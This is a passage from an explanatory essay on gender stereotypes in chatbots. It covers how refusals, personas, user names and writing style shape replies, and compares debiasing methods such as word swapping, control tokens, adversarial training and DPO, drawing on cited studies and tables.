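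A fair test would swap the gender in each joke and compare how often the model refuses each version. Many familiar jokes change meaning when the gender changes, so raters would also need to judge how insulting each version is. Otherwise, a model that correctly refused the more insulting version could appear biased.

### Does refusing remove a stereotype or hide it?

One view is that refusal training removes a harmful role. If a chatbot with a woman's voice stops flirting with people who harass it, users no longer see a woman who welcomes harassment. The stereotype is in the reply, so replacing the reply removes it, even if the model still associates secretaries with flirtation. The share of acceptable replies rose from 55% to 94.4%, which suggests that developers could already change this behavior substantially in 2020.

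Hafner takes the opposing view that refusal hides a stereotype and leaves its milder forms in place. The evidence supports her when the same association can affect another task. For example, the models that Bai and colleagues tested seldom refused to divide up work and tended to make men the leaders.

The train story is another example of what a refusal rule can miss. OpenAI's rule requires the model to leave out explicit details but doesn't cover which character is confident and which is shy. A model could follow the rule and still write about a powerful executive seducing his nervous secretary. A chatbot can also decline a sexual remark in a stereotyped way, such as by giggling and apologizing.

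Refusal training can do more than add polite phrases to a chatbot's responses. OpenAI had technical difficulty training models for its adult mode because it had built them to avoid explicit content, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely after pushback from staff and investors* (2026). But a model that has difficulty producing explicit text may still retain its associations about women and men.

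Refusals can also make a model look less biased than it is. Suppose a model receives 100 prompts that invite a stereotype, declines 90 and gives a stereotyped answer to 8 of the other 10. Its stereotyping rate is 8% if researchers count refusals as neutral answers and 80% if they leave them out. The first figure measures how often users would see a stereotype, and the second measures how often the model stereotypes when it answers.

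## When the chatbot is given a gender or the user reveals one

A few words in a conversation can lead a chatbot to answer two people differently, even if it never refuses a request. The operator may supply those words, for instance by writing "You are Emma, the user's girlfriend" in the hidden instructions, or the user may, by signing a letter "Melissa" or mentioning a husband. The words become part of the text the model continues, so they change which patterns from its training affect the next word.

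### How a few words change a reply

One way to picture this is that the words shift the model's guess about what kind of text it is continuing:

P(reply | cue) = sum, over all kinds of text, of P(kind of text | cue) × P(reply | kind of text)

Suppose people answer a compliment flirtatiously 40% of the time in romantic fiction and 5% of the time elsewhere. If nothing in a conversation suggests romance, a model might assign a 10% probability to the text being romantic fiction, and 8.5% of its replies would be flirtatious. If the instructions call the chatbot a girlfriend but don't tell it to flirt, that probability might rise to 80%, and 33% of its replies would be flirtatious. Models don't perform this calculation explicitly, but a good predictor of text should behave roughly as if it did.

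In this example, the result depends on how strongly the corpus associates the word "girlfriend" with romantic fiction and on how characters in that fiction behave. Counting how often women appear in the corpus wouldn't measure that association or the characters' behavior. The chatbot's responses would differ by gender if fictional girlfriends and boyfriends respond to compliments differently.

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, show that changing one word in a prompt can change how ChatGPT describes a character. They asked it for stories about a person buying a car, going through college or applying for jobs, then replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "non-binary person", collecting 40 stories for each version. Words for resilience came up 27 times in stories about women, 21 in stories about non-binary people, 16 in stories about men and 14 when the prompt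 left gender open.

None of the requests mentioned misgendering, but ChatGPT made it a problem for non-binary characters 13 times. One character says, "I'm non-binary, and my car choice reflects my values of sustainability and innovation." Writers probably mention that someone is non-binary mostly when they are writing about gender. A model trained on such text would then make gender a subject of its own stories about non-binary characters.

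### Personas in training data and in instructions

Early persona chatbots learned their roles from dialogue datasets written for that purpose, such as ConvAI2 and LIGHT, and could pick up the writers' stereotypes about each character.

Developers can usually give today's chatbots a gender with just an instruction, such as "Adopt the identity of my husband", without collecting any dialogue with husbands. The model then relies on whatever it learned to associate with the word "husband" during pretraining and post-training, so its responses are much harder to trace to particular text.

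*AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) describes earlier findings that telling a chatbot to adopt a persona can have unwanted effects. Deshpande and colleagues (2023) reported that some personas made a model's output up to six times as toxic. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT denied any difference in mathematical ability between disabled and non-disabled people. But when told to adopt the identity of a physically disabled person, it replied that it could not do the calculations because of its disability.

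That example has the same structure as the gap between explicit and implicit bias, though it isn't about gender. A 2024 study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did test gender and found that models strongly linked sadness with women and anger with men.

### Girlfriends, husbands and partners

Grogan and colleagues tested romantic personas on five Llama models from Meta, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to act as a girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner, and sometimes also stated the user's role. They also ran the same tests without any instructions. Comparing against this baseline shows the overall effect of a romantic persona, so measuring the effect of gender requires comparing female personas with male ones.

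In one test, the user described abusing or controlling the chatbot, with lines such as "I put you down and criticized you", and asked which emotion it associated with the event. When it had to choose from a list, the largest Llama 3 model picked anger for abusive situations more often with a boyfriend or husband persona than with a girlfriend or wife persona. Without a persona, it picked anger about as often as it did with a female one, so the male personas seem to have made it pick anger more often.

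The result changed when the model could name any emotion. Both the husband persona and the model with no persona answered "anger" most often. The girlfriend persona favored words like "hurt" and "fear", and the boyfriend persona gave "hurt" more often than the husband did. The other personas therefore seem to have reduced the anger. The difference between boyfriend and husband shows that role matters as well as gender, so comparing a girlfriend with a husband would mix the two effects.

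Across all five models, Grogan and colleagues found no significant evidence that personas made the choice of emotions more stereotyped overall. In abusive situations, models with a female persona chose stereotypically female emotions less often than models without a persona.

Another test measured how easily the user could sway the model. The researchers described a controlling or abusive situation, asked the model to classify it, and sometimes suggested the right or wrong answer. Their score simplifies to

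influence = accuracy after a correct suggestion − accuracy after a wrong suggestion

relative score = (influence with the persona / influence without it) − 1

If a model without a persona were right 90% of the time after correct suggestions and 80% after wrong ones, its influence score would be 10 points. A persona that raised this to 20 points would have a relative score of 1. So would a persona that raised another model's score from 1 point to 2, so a high relative score can reflect a very small change.

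In the Llama 3 models, male personas were the most easily influenced when the situation involved control, and female personas the least, the opposite of what someone who expects an AI girlfriend to be compliant might predict. In the older Llama 2 models, by contrast, every persona was less easily influenced than the model with no persona. However, one Llama 2 model left almost 90% of the questions about abuse unanswered, so its score is based on a small and probably unusual set of replies.

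A word-association test gave similarly mixed results. For the largest Llama 3 model, female personas had the highest bias scores on words about abuse but the lowest on words about submissiveness. These scores combine gendered pairs, such as men's and women's names, with pairs like "attractive" and "ugly", so they don't measure gender stereotypes alone.

The experiments show that a romantic persona changes a model's answers, but not that it reliably produces a submissive girlfriend. The models were sorting words, naming emotions and choosing between options, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary conversation. They don't show whether a girlfriend persona flirts or apologizes more than a boyfriend persona over a long chat. Complaints about companion apps such as Replika don't show this either, since product features also affected those conversations.

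Developers can also train a model to refuse certain roles. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model not to engage in romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18. For those users, an instruction to act as a girlfriend should have little effect, whatever the pretraining text contains.

### What the wording asks for and what the model adds

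A persona's description may itself request the behavior that looks stereotyped. The word "girlfriend" implies affection, and an instruction to be "eager to please" asks for compliance from any character. To separate these effects, a researcher could vary the name and the description independently. Suppose four personas receive the same compliments, and the researcher counts flirtatious replies:

| Persona's name | No manner stated | "Eager to please" |
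|---|---|---|
| Emma | 12% | 30% |
| Edward | 10% | 20% |

The phrase adds 10 percentage points for Edward, which the wording of the instruction is enough to explain. Emma's name adds only 2 points without the phrase but 10 with it. The extra 8 points come from the model, which associates eagerness with flirtation more strongly for a woman than for a man. A test using only the plain personas would have shown almost no gender difference.

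Grogan and colleagues changed only the role in the instructions, so comparing "wife" with "husband" is fair. They didn't vary the persona's manner, and commercial companions often have much longer descriptions. They also quote a warning that users can customize these companions to be more submissive. If a user asks for a submissive girlfriend and gets one, the submissiveness comes from the request, and the training data explains at most the details.

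### How people treat agents labeled female

Users also behave differently toward a chatbot depending on its apparent gender. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found that people exploited female-labeled AI agents and distrusted male-labeled ones more than they did humans with the same labels. They also cite research showing that people usually think of ChatGPT as male but can see it as female when a description emphasizes abilities such as emotional support.

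Bhutia's *AI Gender Bias* (2026) describes a University of Limerick experiment in which 189 people worked with AI assistants in a virtual-reality office and then divided money between themselves and the assistants. They gave the male-looking assistant 10.25% more than the female-looking one, although both used the same technology. Participants said the assistant's gender didn't matter to them.

Such reactions could reach the training data of later models. If users are ruder to Emma than to Edward and a developer trains on their conversations, the data will contain more examples of hostility toward a female character. Neither study tested this.

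### Names in ChatGPT conversations

Most people talk to a chatbot that has no stated gender, but the chatbot may have some information about theirs. When OpenAI published its study of names in 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. It could get the name from Memory, a feature that stores facts from earlier conversations, or from custom instructions, a profile that the user writes.

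Eloundou and colleagues found that the effect of a user's name depended on how the software presented it to the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate of harmful stereotypes was about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from custom instructions. This may be partly because the custom-instructions message told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should mention the profile only when it was directly related.

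The study also compared four instruction-tuned models before and after reinforcement learning, on 19 tasks selected partly because they had shown bias. The finished models' harmful-stereotype scores were roughly 3 to 12 times lower. Both versions of each model had the same pretraining, so the pretraining text can't explain the drop, although it is a plausible source of the original bias. The researchers note that other safeguards added after instruction tuning may have contributed.

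Subtler differences remained in the finished GPT-4o-mini. When a language model compared pairs of replies, it rated the reply written for a woman's name as simpler 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Stories for women also had a female main character slightly more often. But human raters agreed only moderately with the model about which replies were simpler. The study found no significant gender difference in accuracy, clarity or other measures of quality.

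OpenAI has continued to test for this kind of bias in what it calls first-person fairness evaluations, including one in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5.

### Advice to girls and boys

A stated gender is a much clearer signal to the model than a stored name. *Selvitys* (2026), an article in the Finnish magazine Demokraatti, reports on an audit of ChatGPT 5.3 by the children's rights organization Plan International. The testers used a private browser window so that earlier conversations would not affect the answers. ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who presented as girls, and medicine and firefighting to those who presented as boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay, which matches the salary gaps in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*.

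In its health advice, ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys. When asked about weight, it more often recommended walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sports to boys.

Demokraatti gives no counts for these tests, so the examples show what kinds of differences occurred but not how common they were. The audit tested only a finished product, so it can't show which stage of training caused these differences.

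### Messages written for women and men

Users can also reveal someone else's gender, for example when they ask for help writing to a sister or a male colleague. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, gave 13 models 150 requests for persuasive messages, each in a female and a male version. One request was for a message persuading "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. GPT-4o then compared each pair of messages on 19 qualities, such as warmth, directness and appeals to emotion, using a scale from −3 to 3.

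Every model wrote differently to women and men. Messages to women were generally warmer, more polite and more focused on relationships, while messages to men were more direct and more focused on practical goals. When Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother about learning a language together, it called the idea "a game-changer for our careers". In the version for a sister, it wrote of quality time and an exciting journey.

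The pattern does not seem to result from using GPT-4o as the judge. In a check of Llama 3.3's output, human raters also found the messages to women warmer and those to men more assertive. When the researchers replaced the gendered words in those messages with neutral ones and had GPT-4o score them again, the results hardly changed. Newer models weren't necessarily better, since GPT-5 showed a larger overall gap than GPT-4.1.

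Pauli and colleagues point out that the differences match research on how women and men are taught to speak, but here the woman or man was the reader, not the speaker. The models may be writing to women in a style that their training text associates with women writers. The study didn't investigate causes, so this is only one possible explanation.

The researchers also requested political arguments "targeting a female / male audience". Those results are harder to interpret because "targeting" implies that the argument should be adapted to the audience's gender. A request to write to "my female coworker" mentions her gender without implying that the message should depend on it, so differences in those messages are better evidence of a stereotype.

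One model, GPT-5 mini, showed a similar pattern when it wrote in 15 other languages. The size of the gap in each language did not correlate with gender inequality in the matching country. The requests and the word "female" were always in English, so the test can't show whether the training text in each language contains the same stereotypes.

### Writing style as a cue

Even when users never mention gender, their wording may affect the reply. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), the Johns Hopkins study that Dunham reported on, used 427 real requests from the WildChat collection for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles, one using features that earlier research associates with women and one avoiding them. The features were hedges like "maybe", tag questions like "isn't it?", words like "we" and "our", and adjectives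 like "lovely".

The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4 and to versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Replies to the woman-associated style generally used shorter words and were easier to read, with the clearest differences in emails and job applications. They were also less formal for all three types of document. Replies to the two styles did not differ in politeness or on a measure of confident, authoritative language. However, Dunham reports that in a preliminary test, an AI judge that compared replies for authority and competence usually chose the one written for the man-associated style.

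One pair of requests shows how hard it is to change only the style. The man-associated version was "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team", and the other was "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team". The second request invites collaboration, and the model offered to help and introduced a draft before starting the email. If the scores covered the whole reply, this friendly introduction would have lowered the formality score, even if the email itself was as formal as the one for the first request.

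The model might also have copied the user's style. To check, the researchers used the complexity of the requests to predict the complexity of GPT-4's replies, and found that it explained at most 34% of the variation. This figure covers variation among all replies, so it doesn't measure how much of the gap between the two styles comes from copying. If the styles differed by 0.3 standard deviations, copying could cause that entire gap and still explain only about 2% of the variation.

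A separate analysis tested whether the replies scored differently because they repeated the user's hedges, tag questions and other features. Repetition explained part of the difference on a few measures, but most of the difference remained. The model could still be matching the general tone of the request.

### Does the model infer that the user is a woman?

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat a user's writing style as a sign of gender and respond with a stereotype, but their own test with names gives a reason to doubt this. When they added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, the name had no significant effect on the complexity of the replies. If the model wrote more simply because it inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should also have led to simpler replies.

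Van Koevering and Field also trained simple classifiers to detect the style and the name's gender from the internal activity of a small Llama model. Both were easiest to detect in the same layer, which they see as a sign of a shared mechanism, but the two signals were largely independent within that layer. The classifiers identified the style 98.8% of the time and the name's gender 71.7% of the time. The high accuracy for style is unsurprising, since the two styles contain different words.

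A simpler explanation is that the model has learned to answer casual, tentative requests in plainer language. In its training text, people who write "maybe we could" may mostly receive informal replies, whatever their gender. Van Koevering and Field acknowledge that their results apply to anyone who writes this way. If women use this style more often, they would still be worse off on average, even with a model that has no stereotype about women's writing.

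The name test may have missed an effect of names. It used about 1,000 requests, too few to reliably detect a preference as small as the 52.1% that OpenAI found. The sign-off instruction was also a weak cue, because people often draft letters for someone else.

### Why designed tests find more than real conversations

OpenAI found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, while Pauli and colleagues found significant differences in every model they tested. These results are compatible, partly because the studies used very different requests. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's requests are for stories or career advice, 4% of the replies to those requests contain a stereotype, and no other replies do. The rate of stereotypes would be 0.08% in a random sample of conversations, but 4% in a test made up entirely of requests for stories and career advice.

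Another difference is that OpenAI looked only for harmful stereotypes, while Pauli and colleagues counted any consistent difference in tone. The judge in OpenAI's study might well have rated the two messages about learning a language as harmless, although the contrast between career and quality time is familiar.

The strength of the cue also matters. "My female coworker" states gender in the request itself, while a stored name is background information, sometimes accompanied by an instruction to ignore it. The rewritten requests in the Johns Hopkins study combined several features that are each rare in practice. In WildChat, about 5% of the full-sentence requests contained hedges and fewer than 1% contained tag questions.

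An effect on one request can look much smaller when averaged over users. If 20% of women's requests and 10% of men's used a style that lowered the reply by one school grade, the average gap between women and men would be only a tenth of a grade, even though each affected reply would be a full grade lower.

Audits of real conversations can also underestimate the problem. OpenAI's method varied only the user's name, and *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that other information about users probably affects replies too. Even at a net rate of 0.1%, a million pairs of replies would contain 1,000 more ordinary stereotypes than reversed ones.

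A designed test is better for finding out whether a model has a stereotype, and an audit is better for estimating how often users encounter one. The rates they produce don't measure harm, because one low salary recommendation could harm a user more than hundreds of slightly simpler emails.

### When adapting to a user is useful

It is sometimes better to treat users differently, because a fact about them can change which answer is correct. A pregnant user needs different medical advice from one who isn't pregnant, and a translator needs to know whether an Italian speaker would use the masculine "diventato" or the feminine "diventata". Using a name to address someone or fill in a form is equally uncontroversial.

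Deciding whether to adapt a reply to a user's gender is difficult when gender only changes the odds that the reply will suit them. Eloundou and colleagues describe the argument that adapting to demographic patterns could make replies more useful on average, and the counterargument that a name is not a reliable guide to who someone is. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men who ask for an exercise plan would prefer dancing to weights. A chatbot that recommends dancing to women and weights to men would suit 60% of users, compared with 50% if it chose at random. But it would give the wrong plan to 40% of each group, and asking users one question about their preferences could avoid most of those mistakes.

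Some of the people Gaba and colleagues interviewed suggested that chatbots ask clarifying questions instead of making assumptions. Questions take time, so they make more sense for a fitness plan than for a joke. Often the user has already given better information than gender, such as an injury or a goal.

When a warning has little downside, the chatbot can give it to everyone. Suppose equal numbers of girls and boys ask about dieting, and 4% of the girls and 1% of the boys are at risk of an eating disorder. Warning only the girls would reflect their higher risk but miss one in five of the young people at risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles difficult conversations with teenagers about eating disorders better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reports its scores by topic, not by gender, so they don't show whether boys and girls now receive the same warnings.

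An accurate prediction of a user's pay can be bad salary advice. Women earn less than men on average in many jobs, so a model that estimated a woman's likely pay might give a lower figure. But a woman asking what salary to request has the same reason to ask for the market rate as a man with the same qualifications in the same job, and advising her to ask for less helps to preserve the pay gap.

Adapting to a user's writing style is also sometimes useful. Someone who asks a casual question may want a casual explanation, but a job application should be formal even if the user asks for it casually. Van Koevering and Field therefore propose training models to write for the document's audience instead of matching the tone of the request. The models in their study already did this for politeness. The woman-associated requests contained at least seven times as many polite expressions, but the replies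 to them were no more polite.

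## Changing the data to reduce stereotypes

Van Koevering and Field propose training chatbots to write for a document's audience, which would require new examples. Most other attempts to reduce gender stereotypes also change the text a model learns from. The computing time needed depends largely on when the change is made. According to Trhlik and colleagues, pretraining even BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in missing words, takes more than 500 hours on a modern graphics processor, while their own miniature models take about 30. Most researchers therefore take a model that has already been pretrained and train it further on altered text. Trhlik and colleagues warn that corrections made after pretraining often hide biases from simple tests without fully removing them.

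### Swapping listed words

Counterfactual data augmentation needs only a list of word pairs and a short program. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "the guy programmed at his computer". The program replaces "guy" and "his" with their listed pairs, "woman" and "her", and adds the new sentence to the training text. The original sentence stays in, so "programmed" now appears once with each gender.

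Swapping gendered words can produce ungrammatical sentences because "her" has two masculine counterparts, "his" and "him". A list that pairs "her" only with "his" would turn "She fixed her laptop, and a customer thanked her" into "He fixed his laptop, and a customer thanked his." A program that checks each word's grammatical role can avoid most of these mistakes.

Swaps that are grammatical but false are harder to catch. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, point to sentences like "She needs to see a gynecologist", which a swap would turn into bad medical information for most men. A sentence about American women winning the constitutional right to vote in 1920 would become one about men. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) calls such errors "factuality changes" and gives the example of a "King Victor", presumably Queen Victoria in the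 original. A developer could exclude sentences about health and history from swapping, but a word list can't identify them.

### Three remedies in a fantasy game

Dinan and colleagues compared word swapping with two other methods on conversations from LIGHT, a fantasy game. To swap words, they copied every conversation that contained a gendered word and, in the copy, replaced each word on their list with its male or female counterpart.

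The second method was to commission new text. Workers rewrote each gendered persona for the opposite gender, for example by writing a queen to match a king. They also swapped the gender of the other people in the description, so a daughter described through her father became a son described through his mother. Other workers invented new characters, and the researchers discarded the men, who outnumbered the women three to one. The two steps added 2,629 personas, and the game then had 646 female and 608 male characters. Workers then played some of these characters in 507 new conversations, with instructions to treat women and men as equals, which added about 6% to the original dialogue.

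The third method labels the training text without changing its wording. Before training, a program sorted every reply into one of four categories: no gendered words, only female ones, only male ones, or both. It then added a marker for the category, called a control token, to the end of the conversation before the reply. The model learned which kind of reply follows each marker, so an operator can later select the kind of reply by choosing its marker.

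The table compares the models on conversations they had not seen. The last column shows how many words each model's replies shared with the replies people wrote, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Male share of gendered words, where the person used only female ones | Gendered words per 100 words, where the person used none | Overlap with the person's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78.0% | 2.37 | 11.4 |
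| Swapped copies | 56.2% | 0.88 | 11.6 |
| New personas and dialogues | 72.1% | 2.76 | 10.4 |
| Control tokens | 2.7% | 0.14 | 11.4 |
| All three | 7.1% | 0.14 | 12.0 |

Control tokens look far better than the other methods in a comparison that favors them. During the test, the researchers gave the model the marker that matched the person's actual reply. The marker therefore indicated in advance whether to use female words. In normal use, nobody has written the reply yet, so the operator has to pick a marker without that information.

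A fairer test uses the same marker for every conversation. When Dinan and colleagues set the combined model to use both male and female words, about half of its gendered words were male. But it used about nine gendered words per hundred words, more than people used in any of the four categories. With the marker for no gendered words, the model almost stopped using them, and its replies overlapped slightly more with human replies than the original model's did.

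Word swapping reduced the number of gendered words in the chatbot's responses as well as balancing them, possibly because of how the software chose words. For example, if a model gave "king" a probability of 40% and "friend" 30%, training on swapped copies would split the 40% evenly between "king" and "queen". A method that favors likely words would then choose "friend", because "king" and "queen" would each have only 20%.

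The new commissioned dialogues did little to reduce stereotypes by themselves, probably because they made up such a small part of the training text. They also seem to have made the model's replies slightly less human-like. Nobody tested a larger amount, so commissioned text may still work.

The combined model's replies were offensive 10.37% of the time, compared with 14.25% for the original model. Dinan and colleagues didn't report this figure for each method, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. They also had people chat with both models and asked other people to judge the conversations. The judges had more trouble guessing the combined model's gender but found it just as engaging as the original. The combined model used the marker for no gendered words throughout that test, so the result doesn't show whether people would enjoy talking to a model that writes equally about women and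 men.

### Adversarial training and small edited datasets

Swapping worked much less well on ordinary social media text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, trained simple chatbots on Twitter conversations and on Reddit discussions of films. They then sent each chatbot 30,000 pairs of messages that differed only in their gendered words. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier rated as offensive:

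| Training | Twitter, messages about men | Twitter, messages about women | Reddit, messages about men | Reddit, messages about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 17.5% | 22.3% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Swapped copies | 30.8% | 32.1% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Adversarial training | 12.8% | 13.3% | 17.4% | 17.8% |

Adding gender-swapped copies of the training data narrowed the gap between genders on Twitter but made replies to both more offensive. On Reddit, the copies widened the gap. The model trained on them also gave stock replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that." Liu and colleagues argue that pushing a chatbot to answer the same way for both genders makes it bland and can produce nonsense such as "he gave birth to a baby".

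Their alternative was adversarial training, which trains one model to make another fail. They first collected sentences that mentioned only one gender and removed any that were offensive, strongly emotional, or about careers or family. They used the remaining sentences to train a program to separate acceptable signs of gender, such as "she" or "actress", from the rest of a sentence's content. They then trained the chatbot against a classifier that predicted gender from that other content. If the chatbot is ruder about women, the classifier can use the rudeness to predict the gender, so training discourages the rudeness.

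Liu and colleagues' retraining nearly closed the gender gap in offensive replies without making the replies less varied. Whether it removed stereotypes depends on what the researchers had accepted as a harmless sign of gender. When a message described a sick boy, the retrained chatbot replied, "He is a very handsome man." For a sick girl, it wrote that "she is a beautiful woman". The researchers present this contrast as a success because the chatbot had learned to treat "handsome" and "beautiful" as acceptable signs of gender. But both replies comment on a sick child's looks, and a method that protects such words can't remove a stereotype about appearance.

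Thakur and colleagues looked for a remedy that needed far fewer resources. They used BERT to find the passages where its confidence in male and female words differed most, then edited only 10 to 100 of them. One version replaced every gendered word with "person". Another changed "he" to "they" and "schoolgirl" to "schoolkid". A third changed "he" to "he or she" and "boy" to "either girl or boy". They then trained BERT on the edited words.

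The third version worked best on StereoSet, a test in which a score of 50 means that a model prefers stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words equally often. Ten passages lowered BERT's score from 60.3 to 59.4, and 100 lowered it to 58.0. But BERT's score for preferring meaningful words to meaningless ones also fell, from 84.2 to 78.7, perhaps because phrases like "either girl or boy" sound odd in most sentences. The version with "they" had almost no effect on that score, but it didn't lower the stereotype score either. Thakur and colleagues do not claim that their method reduces bias in practical tasks.

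### Letting a larger model rewrite the text

Newer methods use a language model to edit the text, which can adjust the whole sentence. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that plain swaps harm a model's fluency because the new sentences don't resemble its training text. They swapped the gendered words first, then used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rephrase each sentence with more context. They used the smaller model they wanted to improve to help filter the results, dropping the sentences whose meaning was most uncertain to that model, for example the most uncertain 30%. In tests on five small models, this reduced bias more than plain swapping did and preserved more of the models' language ability.

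The weakness of this approach is that the model editing the text has stereotypes too. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 to swap the genders in fairy tales for *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023), it sometimes changed the plot to suit the new gender. In one story, a male character went into battle, but the woman who replaced him avoided the war. A corpus of such rewrites would have equal numbers of women and men but would still teach a model that men do the fighting. Combining the language model with fixed swapping rules gave more consistent results, though it made some mistakes with possessive pronouns.

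Trhlik and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to remove hostile language. About 3.4% of the sentences in their small corpus were toxic or hateful. When a large Llama model rewrote these sentences politely, bias in the newly trained model fell only a little, perhaps because the rewrites introduced Llama's own biases. Deleting the sentences reduced bias much more. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not, so the hostile text seems to have been responsible. However, filters for harmful text can remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, so a developer would need to check which groups the deleted text mentions.

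They got better results from rewriting with a model trained specifically to swap references to gender and race at random. This reduced bias more than plain word swapping did and slightly improved language ability. A narrow editing task may leave a model less room to add new content than a general request to rephrase.

### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Instruction tuning and preference training can give very different results. Mahesh (2025) compared them in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was" with at least one word suggesting independence or drive, like "confident", and at least one suggesting care for others, like "supportive". The prompt didn't mention either requirement, so the model had to learn them from training.

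After instruction tuning on 750 examples, 99.87% of the sentences met both requirements. After preference training with DPO on 750 pairs, about 4.5% did, and two thirds had neither kind of word. Mahesh explains that a preference pair teaches a model that one answer is better than another, but not that an answer must have both features. Suppose a model writes a balanced sentence once in 1,000 attempts and an unbalanced one 100 times. If training makes balanced sentences ten times as likely and leaves the others alone, the margin that DPO tries to increase grows by

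log 10 − log 1 ≈ 2.3

The training has succeeded by its own measure, yet only 1% of the sentences are balanced.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, however. A program generated the supervised examples from 18 sentence patterns and the same 20 words that the test looked for, so the training data contained close copies of the right answers. The supervised training also used a learning rate four times as high, which changes a model more at each step. And developers usually apply DPO to a model that can already produce the desired answer. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses DPO to train a model that rewrites biased sentences, a task where producing the less biased of two versions is a natural goal.

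The task is also a weak test of how a model treats women and men, because the sentences don't need to mention anyone's gender. A model could pass by calling every nurse and engineer "confident and caring" and still describe a female engineer quite differently when asked for a story about her.

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, tested gender directly and also found that supervised examples worked better than direct preference optimization (DPO). They asked four open models for a worker's gender 100 times per occupation and compared the shares with a target. When the target was an equal split, the models began 25 to 36 percentage points away. Supervised examples brought them within 5 to 9 points. DPO left every model 50 points away in both the British and the American tests, meaning the models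 gave every worker in an occupation the same gender.

A lack of demonstrations is a less likely explanation for this failure, because each model had some supervised training before DPO began. The pairs favored neither gender, since half rated a woman above a man and half rated a man above a woman. Jiang and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes a model toward a single best answer, while an even split requires it to keep two answers equally likely.

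Their own method gives control tokens a new use. In LIGHT, an operator chose the token, but here the model draws it at random before answering. If the target share of women is 0.21 and the model gives the female token a probability of p, training minimizes

loss = 0.21 × ln(0.21/p) + 0.79 × ln[0.79/(1 − p)]

The loss is zero when p is 0.21 and about 0.08 when p is 0.08. A second part of the training teaches the model to write an answer that matches the token. This table shows how far one model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up from two targets for American workers, in percentage points:

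| Method | Naming a gender, distance from an equal split | Naming a gender, distance from workforce shares | Stories, distance from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31 | 13 | 38 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 41 | 23 | 35 |
| Supervised examples | 5 | 25 | 37 |
| DPO | 50 | 18 | 36 |
| Calibrated tokens | 6 | 9 | 38 |

Stating the target in the prompt made short answers worse. A model that answers each request separately has no record of its other answers, so it can't keep a tally to reach 21%. Training on supervised examples worked well for an equal split but moved this model further from the workforce shares. Only the calibrated tokens came close to both targets.

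None of this carried over to stories about a worker's day, where all the methods left the model about as far from an equal gender split as before. The same kind of token did change the mood of the stories. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the link between occupation and gender is harder to override in longer text. This is the most discouraging result so far for fixing a chatbot's stories, although the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. Ordinary post-training can change the gender of characters, since it gave Olmo 3's stories many more women.

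### What equal counts leave in place

Balancing a corpus changes how often women appear but may not change what they do. One LIGHT character is a wife who cooks and cleans for her husband, and swapping the genders adds a husband who does the same for his wife. The text no longer links cleaning to women, which is an improvement, but the original wife remains, and neither version gives a woman anything else to do. Dinan and colleagues therefore also commissioned new characters. For the same reason, swapping can't teach a chatbot to object to flirtation or abuse unless some characters in the text already do.

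Treating everyone alike can also cause errors when a difference is real. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested four bias-reduction methods on questions whose correct answer depends on recognizing a difference between groups. The methods nearly always made results worse, and some models got questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that a model may fail this way even when it has the relevant knowledge, because it applies the easier rule of treating all groups the same instead of working out whether a difference matters. If so, adding gender-swapped text could strengthen the rule that causes the mistakes.

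### Equal shares, workforce shares or no gender

Anyone who balances training data has to decide what balance means. A set of 100 stories about American software developers could include 50 women, for an equal split, or 21, to match their share of the workforce. The stories could also leave out the developers' gender.

The argument for equal shares is that invented characters need not match the real workforce. A story about a female carpenter is no less accurate than one about a male carpenter, and a child who reads many stories of both kinds learns that women and men can both be carpenters. Jiang and colleagues mention educational texts as a use for this target. It also requires no statistics, so a developer can apply it to traits and hobbies as well as jobs. Its main weaknesses are that an equal split between women and men leaves out nonbinary people and would be wrong for some settings,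 such as the crew of an eighteenth-century warship.

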